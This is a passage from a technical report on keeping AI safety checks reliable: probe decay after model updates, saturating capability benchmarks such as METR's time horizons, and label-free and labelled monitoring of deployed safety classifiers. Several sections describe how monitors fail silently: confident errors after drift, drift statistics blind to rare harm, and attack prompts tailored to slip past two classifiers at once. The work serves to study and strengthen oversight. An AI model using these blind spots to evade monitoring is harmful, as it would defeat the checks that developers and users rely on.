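The predictor cannot certify the probes it ranks as low-risk, because it never uses a measurement from the updated model. If two safety adapters have the same description but one training run went badly, a given probe gets the same prediction for both. A probe's AUC can also hold steady while its catch rate halves, as happened with Mistral, and the predictor could rank such a probe as low-risk because it was trained on falls in AUC. It improved least on past averages when the model was unfamiliar, which is common for developers. Duan recommends using it to decide what to check first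 and says it must not replace the checks.

### Random noise and confident errors

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much more alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained classifiers to recognize toxic comments from the embeddings of two small Qwen models. They then added random noise to the embeddings, rather than updating the models, and rescaled each embedding to length 1. Noise with a stated size of 0.02 reduced AUC from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. They describe noise of this size as a rotation of about 1 degree, and conclude that developers must retrain such classifiers with every model update.

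The 1-degree figure is wrong for the random noise described in the paper. The formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each coordinate separately, so the total length of the noise over *d* coordinates is about 0.02 × √*d*. In so many dimensions, random noise is almost at right angles to the embedding, so it rotates the embedding by about arctan(0.02 × √*d*). With the smaller model's 896 coordinates, the noise has a length of 0.60 and the rotation is about 31 degrees. With 1,000 coordinates, the rotation is 32 degrees.

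In a length-1 embedding with 896 coordinates, a typical coordinate is about 0.033, so noise of 0.02 per coordinate is about 60% as large as the signal. Sahoo and colleagues found that AUC dropped little when the noise was below 0.01 (a rotation of about 17 degrees), but performance was near random at 0.028 (about 40 degrees).

A figure of 1 degree would be correct for another version of the experiment, which added the same vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. That shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, so it should hardly affect AUC. But the paper reports that AUC fell to about 50% in this version too, at larger shifts, and gives no convincing reason.

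Rotations of 31 degrees from real training do not necessarily ruin a probe. In Tsatsos's reasoning models, the activations for individual prompts rotated by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, a range that includes the noise level at which Sahoo and colleagues' classifiers failed. Yet AUC on the main test set changed by at most about 0.01. This suggests that the kind of movement matters more than its size, though the comparison is rough because a few very large coordinates can dominate such angles.

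Independent noise moves each prompt's activations in a separate random direction, which scrambles the ranking of prompts and leaves no pattern for a map to reverse. Real updates seem to move similar prompts in similar ways, since Duan's maps worked on prompts that weren't used to fit them. Sahoo and colleagues' experiment therefore shows how a linear classifier responds to a severe disturbance, but it doesn't measure how often real updates cause one. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently, and they list how much production models actually drift as an open question.

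Their finding about confidence is more useful. At the noise level where accuracy had dropped to 51.7%, the classifier's average confidence was still 73%, down from 85%. They report that 72% of all errors had a confidence above 80%, although other figures in the paper imply nearly 80% of errors. The cause is the way these classifiers convert a score into a probability:

probability of harm = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

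A score of 2 means an 88% probability that the text is harmful. If a disturbance changes that score to −2, the classifier becomes 88% confident that the text is harmless. Confidence depends only on the distance from the dividing line, so it doesn't show that the text has ended up on the wrong side. Any update that moves prompts well past the line will have the same effect, whether or not it resembles random noise. An operator who monitors average confidence could therefore miss a complete failure.

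Sahoo and colleagues also claim that training a model to follow instructions makes toxic text harder to detect in its embeddings. But they compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter instruction-trained model, so the difference in size could explain the result. Tsatsos compared models of equal size and found the opposite. In all eight comparisons, new probes trained on the chat and reasoning models did slightly better than those trained on the base models.

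### Moving to a different architecture

Duan's updates all keep the model's architecture, and Sahoo and colleagues never replace the model, so neither study tests the move to a new generation with a different architecture. After such a move, the old probe may be impossible to run. For example, a probe with 3,584 weights cannot score a list of 4,096 activations. Shire and Kim had to leave out the move from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason.

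A probe trained on one model may not work on another even if their activations have the same dimensions, because the same coordinate can mean unrelated things in separately trained models. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same number of activations in each layer, but when Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between them, the probes did no better than chance on trivia questions.

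A fitted map can work between two architectures because its matrix does not have to be square. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes how to fit one from ordinary, unlabeled text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), probes transferred from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B in a similar way had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.97, depending on what they were detecting. For another target model, increasing the number of paired examples from about 5,000 to 76,000 raised the average AUC from 0.76 to 0.87.

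Bakker and Louizos avoid using a map between models by describing each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed reference prompts. Every model then produces the same number of values per prompt, whatever its size. They trained probes to recognize unsafe answers to two sets of prompts and moved them between models without retraining.

| Model receiving the probe | AUC, BeaverTails prompts | AUC, Toxic-chat prompts |
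|---|---|---|
| Same model as in training | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Another model from the development group | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The last three models come from families not used to develop the method. These models gave few unsafe answers to the BeaverTails prompts, so their scores are imprecise, but the drop for two of the three is large enough to take seriously. A new model may still contain the information that a transferred probe fails to detect. On a separate task, predicting whether a mathematical solution would be correct, a transferred probe had an AUC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one trained on that model reached 0.79.

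A developer moving to a new architecture should therefore plan to train and certify a new probe. The labelled prompts are more useful than the old probe's weights because the developer can run them through any future model. A transferred probe can give some protection while the developer trains the new one.

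## Capability evaluations that run out of hard tasks

When a new model solves nearly every task in a capability evaluation, someone has to invent, build and check harder ones, and the next model may arrive before they finish. A probe that fails on a new model is quicker to replace, because the developer can train another from stored examples.

### Why only failures set an upper limit

Suppose a model completes all ten of the hardest tasks in a test, each of which takes a skilled person 16 hours. To see what this reveals about longer tasks, assume that the model's chance of completing a task of length *t* is

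chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*),

where *h* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The table shows how likely ten successes out of ten would be for different values of *h*.

| Value of *h* | Chance of completing all ten tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 0.1% |
| 64 hours | 11% |
| 256 hours | 55% |
| 1,024 hours | 86% |

Ten successes make an *h* of 16 hours very unlikely. But they fit 256 hours well and 1,024 hours even better, so they set no upper limit on the model's ability. If the model failed five tasks, the testers could safely set an upper limit below 256 hours, because a model with that *h* would fail five or more of these tasks only about once in 7,000 attempts.

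A test that models pass easily still has uses, such as checking that a new version has not lost an ability. But a rule-out evaluation works only while models fail it, because it relies on the assumption that a dangerous model would pass.

Very low scores also make models hard to compare. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, so a test can compare models only in the middle of its range. A score of zero can help rule out a capability, but it does not show how close the model came to passing.

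### An index of saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation from three numbers: the best model's score *s*₁, the fifth-best model's score *s*₅, and the number of test items. They first estimate how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance:

standard error = √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / effective sample size}.

They then divide the gap by this standard error to get a ratio *R*, and calculate

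saturation index = e^(−*R*²).

The index runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high.

The index uses the square root of the number of items as the effective sample size. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the square root is meant to keep the largest from looking unsaturated merely because of their size. This choice changes the index greatly. The table gives the index for a 400-item test on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%.

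| | Square root of 400 | All 400 items |
|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error of the gap | 7.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Gap divided by standard error | 0.39 | 1.72 |
| Saturation index | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| Label | High | Low |

The same scores produce opposite labels, and both are questionable. Using the square root makes the standard error 4.5 times as large as it is under the usual formula, which exaggerates the noise. Using all 400 items gives a label of "low" saturation, but the gap between the two models is still smaller than the conventional threshold of 1.96 standard errors, so the test can't reliably separate them.

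When Akhtar and colleagues switched all 60 benchmarks in their study to the full sample size, only 11 (18.3%) kept the same label. The ranking changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. An evaluator can therefore use the index to decide which tests to examine first, but an index above 0.7 is not a good enough reason to retire a test.

The index also doesn't measure how many tasks the models still fail. If the best model scored 42% and the fifth-best 40% on the same 400 tasks, the index would be 0.98, although most of the tasks remain unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation, and such a test could still support a rule-out. With scores of 98% and 80%, the index would be only 0.03, although the best model would fail only 2% of the tasks. For a rule-out, the best model's score and the list of tasks it still fails are more useful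 than the index.

### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues chose 60 text-based benchmarks that appeared in AI developers' reports or in widely cited papers. Saturation was high or very high in 29 of them, including 14 where it was very high. That proportion, nearly half, is approximate because the counts depend on the square-root rule.

Older benchmarks were more often highly saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks released in the previous two years and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The study compared different benchmarks at one moment, so these figures do not show how quickly a given benchmark saturates. It also excluded benchmarks without reasonably current results. If developers stop running saturated tests, many of the oldest ones will be missing from the sample, which could hide a steeper trend.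 The figure for newer benchmarks is more useful for planning because it shows that many are highly saturated within two years of release.

Keeping test sets private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Secrecy can keep answers out of training data, but models can still get better at the tasks. Asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice also had no clear benefit. Benchmarks that experts put together were less saturated than others of similar age.

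Larger tests also had lower saturation, though this is partly a result of the formula. Extra items reduce the standard error, so the same gap in scores gives a lower index. More items of the same difficulty help to compare models with similar scores, but they won't set an upper limit on the capability of a model that can solve them all.

### Time horizons

Most benchmark scores don't show how much harder the next task should be. METR's time horizon does, because it measures difficulty in human working time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the evaluators first pay skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and average the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and the evaluators fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The 50%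 time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%, like *h* in the formula above.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent is often several times faster. An agent can also complete some tasks longer than its horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on about a third. The horizon alone therefore can't rule out a specific dangerous ability, because the dangerous task might be one the model always completes.

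The human times are also uncertain. METR thinks they probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires don't know the project as well as an employee would. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time (how long the best models' horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

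### Estimating how long a test will last

If the horizon of the best models is *h* today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*). The test runs out when this equals the length of the longest tasks it can measure reliably. Solving for *t* gives

useful life = *d* × log₂(longest reliable task / current horizon).

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. A test reliable up to four times the current horizon has two doublings left, and one reliable up to eight times has three.

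METR's own test allows a check. On 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or 4.3 months. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, the formula gives

4.3 × log₂(16 / 2.28) = 4.3 × 2.81 = 12 months.

METR's warning came after nine months. Much of the error in the calculation comes from mixing two versions of the test. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes is from version 1.0, while the 16-hour limit and the doubling time are from version 1.1, which METR introduced in early 2026. On version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes. The table repeats the calculation with that figure and with the one for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025. It also uses the faster doubling time METR estimated from models released since 2024.

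| Starting point | Life if doubling takes 4.3 months | Life if doubling takes 2.9 months | Actual time to warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, version 1.0 (137 minutes) | 12.1 months | 8.2 months | 9 months |
| GPT-5, version 1.1 (214 minutes) | 9.3 months | 6.3 months | 9 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.1 (320 minutes) | 6.8 months | 4.6 months | about 5½ months |

The formula was fairly accurate when given consistent figures. But nobody could have made that forecast in August 2025, because version 1.1 did not exist yet. Version 1.0 gave a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days, from which the formula would have predicted a useful life of about 15 months. Anyone planning with the formula should allow for an error of several months and recalculate whenever a new model is measured.

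A test runs out sooner when it is used to rule out a capability, because the developer needs to exclude the highest plausible ability, not just estimate the most likely one. The current horizon in the formula should then be the upper end of its confidence interval. For GPT-5 on version 1.1, that upper end was 480 minutes, one doubling below the 16-hour limit, so the formula gives 4.3 months. About six months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The estimate was still below 16 hours, but the test could no longer exclude a horizon of well over a working week.

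Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the test being nearly saturated. She adds that it had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for those were more often guesses. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay a METR researcher wrote in a personal capacity, says the best models of early 2026 could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. The estimated upper limit on their ability therefore depended on a handful of failures.

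The formula also assumes that each doubling in task length makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but outside that range it rose almost steadily with each doubling. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a model's horizon is only a few minutes, evaluators should expect the test to run out of hard tasks sooner than the formula predicts. Today's frontier models are far above that range.

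Errors in the human times can cancel out, because the formula uses a ratio. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The predicted life would stay the same if the error affected the longest tasks equally, but it would be off by about 1.2 doublings, or five months, if the error affected only the shorter tasks. That is a real possibility, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1.

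### METR's November 2026 update

METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The paper covers abilities that could speed up AI research, which its full title says "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes two main additions.

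One set of tasks extends the time-horizon scale upwards, because METR estimates that they would take people far longer than those in the original collection. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that on the revised scale, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

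METR also added open-ended tasks that require judgement and cannot be checked automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The judgement tasks are still hard enough for METR to measure stronger models, but perhaps not for long. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, unless usefulness is a stricter standard. Faisal says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. In both accounts, the best models still fall short somewhere, which is necessary for an evaluation to rule out a capability.

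It is harder to forecast how long a hard-to-verify task will stay difficult for models. Expert graders' verdicts have no natural unit like hours, and a trend needs many graded results from many models. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on these tasks to remain difficult to establish. Models also do worse on them than on easily verified tasks, which is a reason not to treat a long time horizon as proof of danger. OpenAI similarly found that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

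By the formula, adding longer tasks extends the collection's useful life only briefly. Suppose the new collection were reliable up to 160 hours, or four working weeks. If the current horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the collection would last 7.2 months. Raising the limit to 320 hours would add only another 3.6 months.

### What developers and testers did at the limit

Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied on the staff survey described earlier and on its impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks. Scores below certain thresholds would have let Anthropic conclude directly that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the model had "roughly reached" those thresholds. None of the 16 survey participants thought the model could do that job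 with current or near-future tools.

The details of the survey are less reassuring than its unanimous result. Some participants thought that sufficiently powerful scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, would already bring the model close to that level. In one automated test, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance compared with Anthropic's standard one. The conclusion therefore depended on what tools people might build, which can't be determined from a survey taken before release. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 participants at random, their unanimous answer would be compatible with up to about 17% of staff disagreeing.

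Anthropic had already written that confidently ruling out its thresholds was "becoming increasingly difficult" for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. A developer that writes this about one model should have harder tasks ready for the next, which in this case came two and a half months later.

METR (2026), an independent evaluator, met the same difficulty that June when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, meant to provide a quick upper limit on the model's abilities before release. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set the limit. It still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made mistakes on difficult instructions, made poor choices in a more open-ended research task, and showed signs of being roughly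 in line with the existing trend. This judgement was sensible given the evidence, but a rule-out test is partly meant to catch a model that jumps ahead of the trend, and an argument from the trend is weakest for such a model.

A test with an all-or-nothing result can become too easy with little warning. If testers record only whether a model breaks into a simulated computer network, for example, the model scores zero whether it was one step from success or twenty. Recording how many stages of the attack each model completes gives earlier warning. The cost of a successful run is also worth tracking, because it can still fall after every run succeeds.

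The Remote Labor Index has been losing headroom more visibly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index can still separate the leading models, and the best one fails more than half of the projects.

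However, the index may not stay useful for long. Test scores tend to rise slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%, so odds are easier to extrapolate than percentages. The best agent's odds of success rose 27-fold in about a year, from about 0.026 to 0.70 successes per failure. A score of 90% means 9 successes per failure, another 13-fold rise, which would take about nine months at the same pace. A straight line through the percentages gives 15 months. Two points make a very rough forecast, and changes in scaffolding or grading could account for part of the rise, but an evaluator who relies on the index should plan to replace it during 2027.

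Some tests of ordinary work still leave models room to improve. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capabilities.

### Replacing a test before it wears out

The new tasks have to be ready before the old ones run out, so the time needed to build them determines when to start. Suppose a team needs six months to write, check and calibrate new tasks, and the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. With a 16-hour limit, the team has to start when the best models reach

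16 / 2^(6/4.3) = about 6 hours.

At that point, the test still seems to have plenty of room to measure stronger models. To rule out a capability, the team should start earlier, when the upper end of the confidence interval reaches six hours.

The cost of human testing is a growing obstacle. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Using 64-hour tasks would take 6,400 hours and only double the task length the test covers. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, an evaluator would need about ten times as much human testing after a year to stay the same distance ahead of the models.

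Evaluators can save money by estimating how long tasks take humans instead of measuring it, as METR did for most of its long tasks. But this makes the time scale least certain for long tasks, which matter most when ruling out a capability. A reasonable compromise is to measure human times on a random sample of the long tasks and use them to check the estimates for the rest.

Harder tasks may not be enough. The same essay predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at its present rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous capabilities in frontier models. It considers three other kinds of evidence:

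- Studies of how much a model helps people with real work, which can take months.
- Expert forecasts and surveys, which may be uninformed or, if a developer surveys its own staff, hard for outsiders to trust.
- Assessments by outside auditors with access to company information, which still depend on public trust in the auditors.

None of these is as quick or as easy to repeat as a good test. They work best if a developer starts them while the test still provides an upper limit, because the developer can then check whether the two kinds of evidence agree.

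Scores on a new test also can't be compared with past scores unless somebody links the new test to the old one. The simplest method is to run the same models on both and compare their odds of success. Suppose model A scores 90% on the old test and 50% on the new one. Its odds are 9 to 1 on the old test and 1 to 1 on the new one, so the odds of success are nine times higher on the old test. If model B scores 80% on the new test, its odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying by nine gives odds of 36 to 1 on the old test, or a score of 97%.

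Checking the link takes more than one shared model. If model C scores 50% on the old test, a factor of nine in the odds predicts 10% on the new one. A score near 10% would support the link, but a score of 30% would mean that the tests differ in more than difficulty, perhaps because the new one relies on different skills. No single factor could then convert one scale to the other. Ho and colleagues extend the idea with a statistical framework that combines many benchmarks into one scale, so that each can contribute while models are in its informative range. This scale is good for tracking long-run progress, but it can't set an upper limit on the ability of a model that solves every available task, because there are no failures to show where that limit is.

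The shared models should score in the middle range on both tests, which is another reason to build the replacement early. Once every current model scores 98% on the old test, only older models can link the two, and developers may have withdrawn them. When METR moved from version 1.0 to 1.1, it re-measured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

That move shows how to manage a replacement well. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced Vivaria, the software that runs the tests, with Inspect, a more widely used system. To find out whether the software changed the results, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly worse with Inspect, but on the new tasks the two systems gave very similar horizons for the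 three models METR tried. Most of the change in the estimates therefore came from the tasks and random variation between runs.

The table shows horizons in minutes for some of the models measured on both versions.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
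| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Scores from one version can't be converted to the other with a single factor, because older models scored lower on the new version and newer models scored higher. This also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A written rule for what belongs in the test would make the next version easier to compare with this one.

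Evaluators can still use the five newer models to roughly convert scores for others of their generation. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes on version 1.0 and no estimate on version 1.1 when METR switched versions. The five models' horizons rose by 7% to 55%, with a median of 18%, so Opus 4.1's horizon on version 1.1 would be between 122 and 177 minutes, and most likely about 135. Evaluators should publish the whole range with any converted score.

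Version 1.1 tightened the upper limits of the intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Within months, however, METR warned that the new version was unreliable above 16 hours. Doubling the number of long tasks had improved the measurements but had not added enough tasks that the next models would fail.

Any threshold tied to a test needs the same conversion as the scores. If a developer had required extra safeguards at a 180-minute horizon, GPT-5 would have needed them under version 1.1 of the test, where it scored 214 minutes, but not under version 1.0, where it scored 138. Developers should therefore specify which version of the test a threshold applies to, and set the threshold again when the test changes, before seeing the next model's score.

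## Checking a deployed classifier for decay

Developers can see when a capability test is running out of hard tasks because every new model's score is on record, but the operator of a deployed classifier has no such record of what it misses. Missed harmful items pass through with the harmless ones, and nobody knows about them until a victim complains or a reviewer looks. Operators can choose from five kinds of check, which range in effort from automatic checks on all traffic to one that needs a person to read every item it covers.

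### Shifts in inputs and scores

The cheapest check compares recent traffic with a sample saved at the last certification. It needs no labels. One common measure, the population stability index (PSI), sorts values into ranges, usually ten, and adds up the following over all of them:

(recent share − old share) × ln(recent share / old share).

Operators commonly treat a PSI above 0.2 as an alarm. Another measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, compares the share of old scores below a given value with the share of recent scores below it, and is the largest such difference over all values. If 60% of the old scores and 45% of the recent ones are below a score of 0.2, the KS statistic is at least 0.15.

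These measures react quickly to large changes. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) fed four safety classifiers 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 mostly harmful ones. In 86.8% of 800 runs, a KS monitor on the scores raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream of harmless prompts. When the monitor compared 100 prompts at a time, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average. But real decay is rarely so drastic, and the experiment measured a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

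When harm is rare, these monitors can miss a complete failure. If harmful requests make up 0.1% of traffic, the classifier could stop recognizing all of them and the KS statistic would change by at most 0.001. Two samples of a million scores each often differ by that much by chance. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) simulated 100 campaigns that mixed new categories of harm into the traffic of the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 at a steadily rising rate. A KS monitor detected all 100, but typically only once the new harms made up 13.4% of traffic.

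Harmful items can also become harder to catch by looking more ordinary. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) reports that one detector's detection rate for malicious software packages fell by 47.66 percentage points in 2023. Attackers had begun to write simpler code, with less of the disguise the detector relied on, so a search for unusual packages would probably have found nothing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that comparing inputs cannot reveal a change in the operator's definition of harm if the traffic stays the same.

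How often a drift detector raises a false alarm depends heavily on sample size. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census data that did not change. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm.

| Records per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

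With ten ranges and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9/*n* for *n* recent records. For 50 records, that is 0.18, just below the alarm limit, and the detector checked 14 features every day.

Checking many features also causes more false alarms with other tests. If each of 14 independent features has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, at least one will raise a false alarm on about half of all days. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of features. Singh credits the correction with a large drop in false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without it, perhaps because the software already applied it by default.

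Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because tiny differences become statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites deployed supply-chain models where every KS test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. Operators should therefore base the alarm limit on the size of the shift and calibrate it on ordinary traffic from several different weeks. In Leong's tests, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent on more varied traffic until the monitor was recalibrated on that traffic.

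Other tools, like the nearest-neighbour novelty score described earlier, look for unusual items one at a time. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot examine two such tools for malware. CADE measures a file's distance from the centre of the nearest known class, and Transcendent compares the file with the training examples of its predicted class. In the paper's main tests, human reviewers received the 500 most unusual files out of about 6,200. Attackers can sometimes get past both the malware classifier and these tools, so a short review queue does not prove that nothing has changed.

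### Disagreement between two detectors

Running a second classifier on the same traffic takes more computing but still needs no labels. According to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), models tend to disagree more on inputs they handle badly than on familiar ones. A rise in disagreement is therefore a more specific sign of decay than a change in the inputs. Comparing the two classifiers also produces a list of items that only the second one flags, which the first may have missed.

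Checking a deployed classifier against a second one fails when both make the same mistake. Leong took 49 attack prompts that one classifier wrongly scored as safe and ran them through other classifiers. Llama Guard caught 37, and the best of the others caught 46. When an attacker could tailor prompts to both classifiers in a pair, both scored 11 of 20 as safe. The study found no strong evidence that a different architecture made the second classifier more useful, although four models were too few to rule it out. An operator should choose the second classifier by testing which attacks it catches that the first one misses.

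Most false alarms come from borderline content, where two classifiers with different rules will always disagree. The operator should track changes in the rate of disagreement and recalculate the normal rate whenever either classifier changes.

### A fixed set of known cases

After every software change, or even every day, the operator runs the classifier on a fixed set of harmful and harmless items with settled labels. A changed verdict usually means something in the system has changed, such as the threshold, the way the software prepares the text, or the model whose activations a probe reads.

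Leong found a fault of this kind in language models that reason before answering, when used as safety monitors. When replies were limited to 16 tokens, three such models used all 16 on reasoning and returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each. Software that treats an empty reply as a default score would keep running without an error message. Testing the monitor on a few known harmful cases would expose the fault in minutes. The check should compare verdicts with the correct labels, because a classifier can stay confident while making errors after a model update.

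A fixed test set, like the fixed benchmarks for safety filters, can't show whether the classifier handles new threats, because it contains none. If developers train on the set, the score can rise while real performance falls. False alarms about decay are rare and easy to investigate, since the operator can look at the few items whose verdicts changed. Most come from random variation in a model's replies or from labels that no longer match the current rules.

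### Freshly collected harmful cases

To test against new threats, the operator has to keep collecting them, for example from paid attackers, security forums or the output of a newly released image generator. The cases must be new to the classifier, and somebody has to confirm that they are harmful.

Suppose the classifier misses none of *n* cases. If its true false negative rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible with 95% confidence, which is about 3/*n*. For a limit of 1%, the smallest sufficient sample is

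ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 cases.

| False negative rate to rule out | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The operator has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding cases after each miss until the result looks good would make the stated confidence false. A small test is also likely to fail a good classifier. A classifier with an actual false negative rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would get through 299 cases without a miss only 22% of the time.

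These sample sizes also assume that the cases are independent and representative. If 299 prompts are rewordings of a single jailbreak, testing on them reveals little about how the filter handles other jailbreaks. Cases that customers reported because the filter missed them overstate the false negative rate, since the version that missed them fails on all of them by definition. If the share of these cases grew from one quarter to the next, the filter would seem to decay even if its performance hadn't changed. The operator should record the source of each case and compare results only within the same source.

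The test also needs fresh harmless items. *CITADEL* (2025) describes a malware detector that increasingly labelled harmless apps from after 2017 as malware, until it missed almost no actual malware. It would have scored excellently on a test of only harmful cases.

### Labelling a sample of real traffic

Only human labels on real traffic can show how much harm is getting through. Reviewing only flagged items can't show this, as the AI-art detector demonstrated, because every miss is among the items that passed. Counting flags can't either because, as Sandoval and Topcu note, harm that slips past a classifier doesn't change the number of items it blocks.

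Labelling a simple random sample usually takes too much work. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a week, of which about 880 are harmful. A random sample of 2,000 would contain fewer than two harmful requests on average, and finding 299 harmful requests would take about 340,000 labels. *DRMD* (2025) cites an estimate that an average company can manually review only 80 apps a day, and at that rate 2,000 labels would take 25 days.

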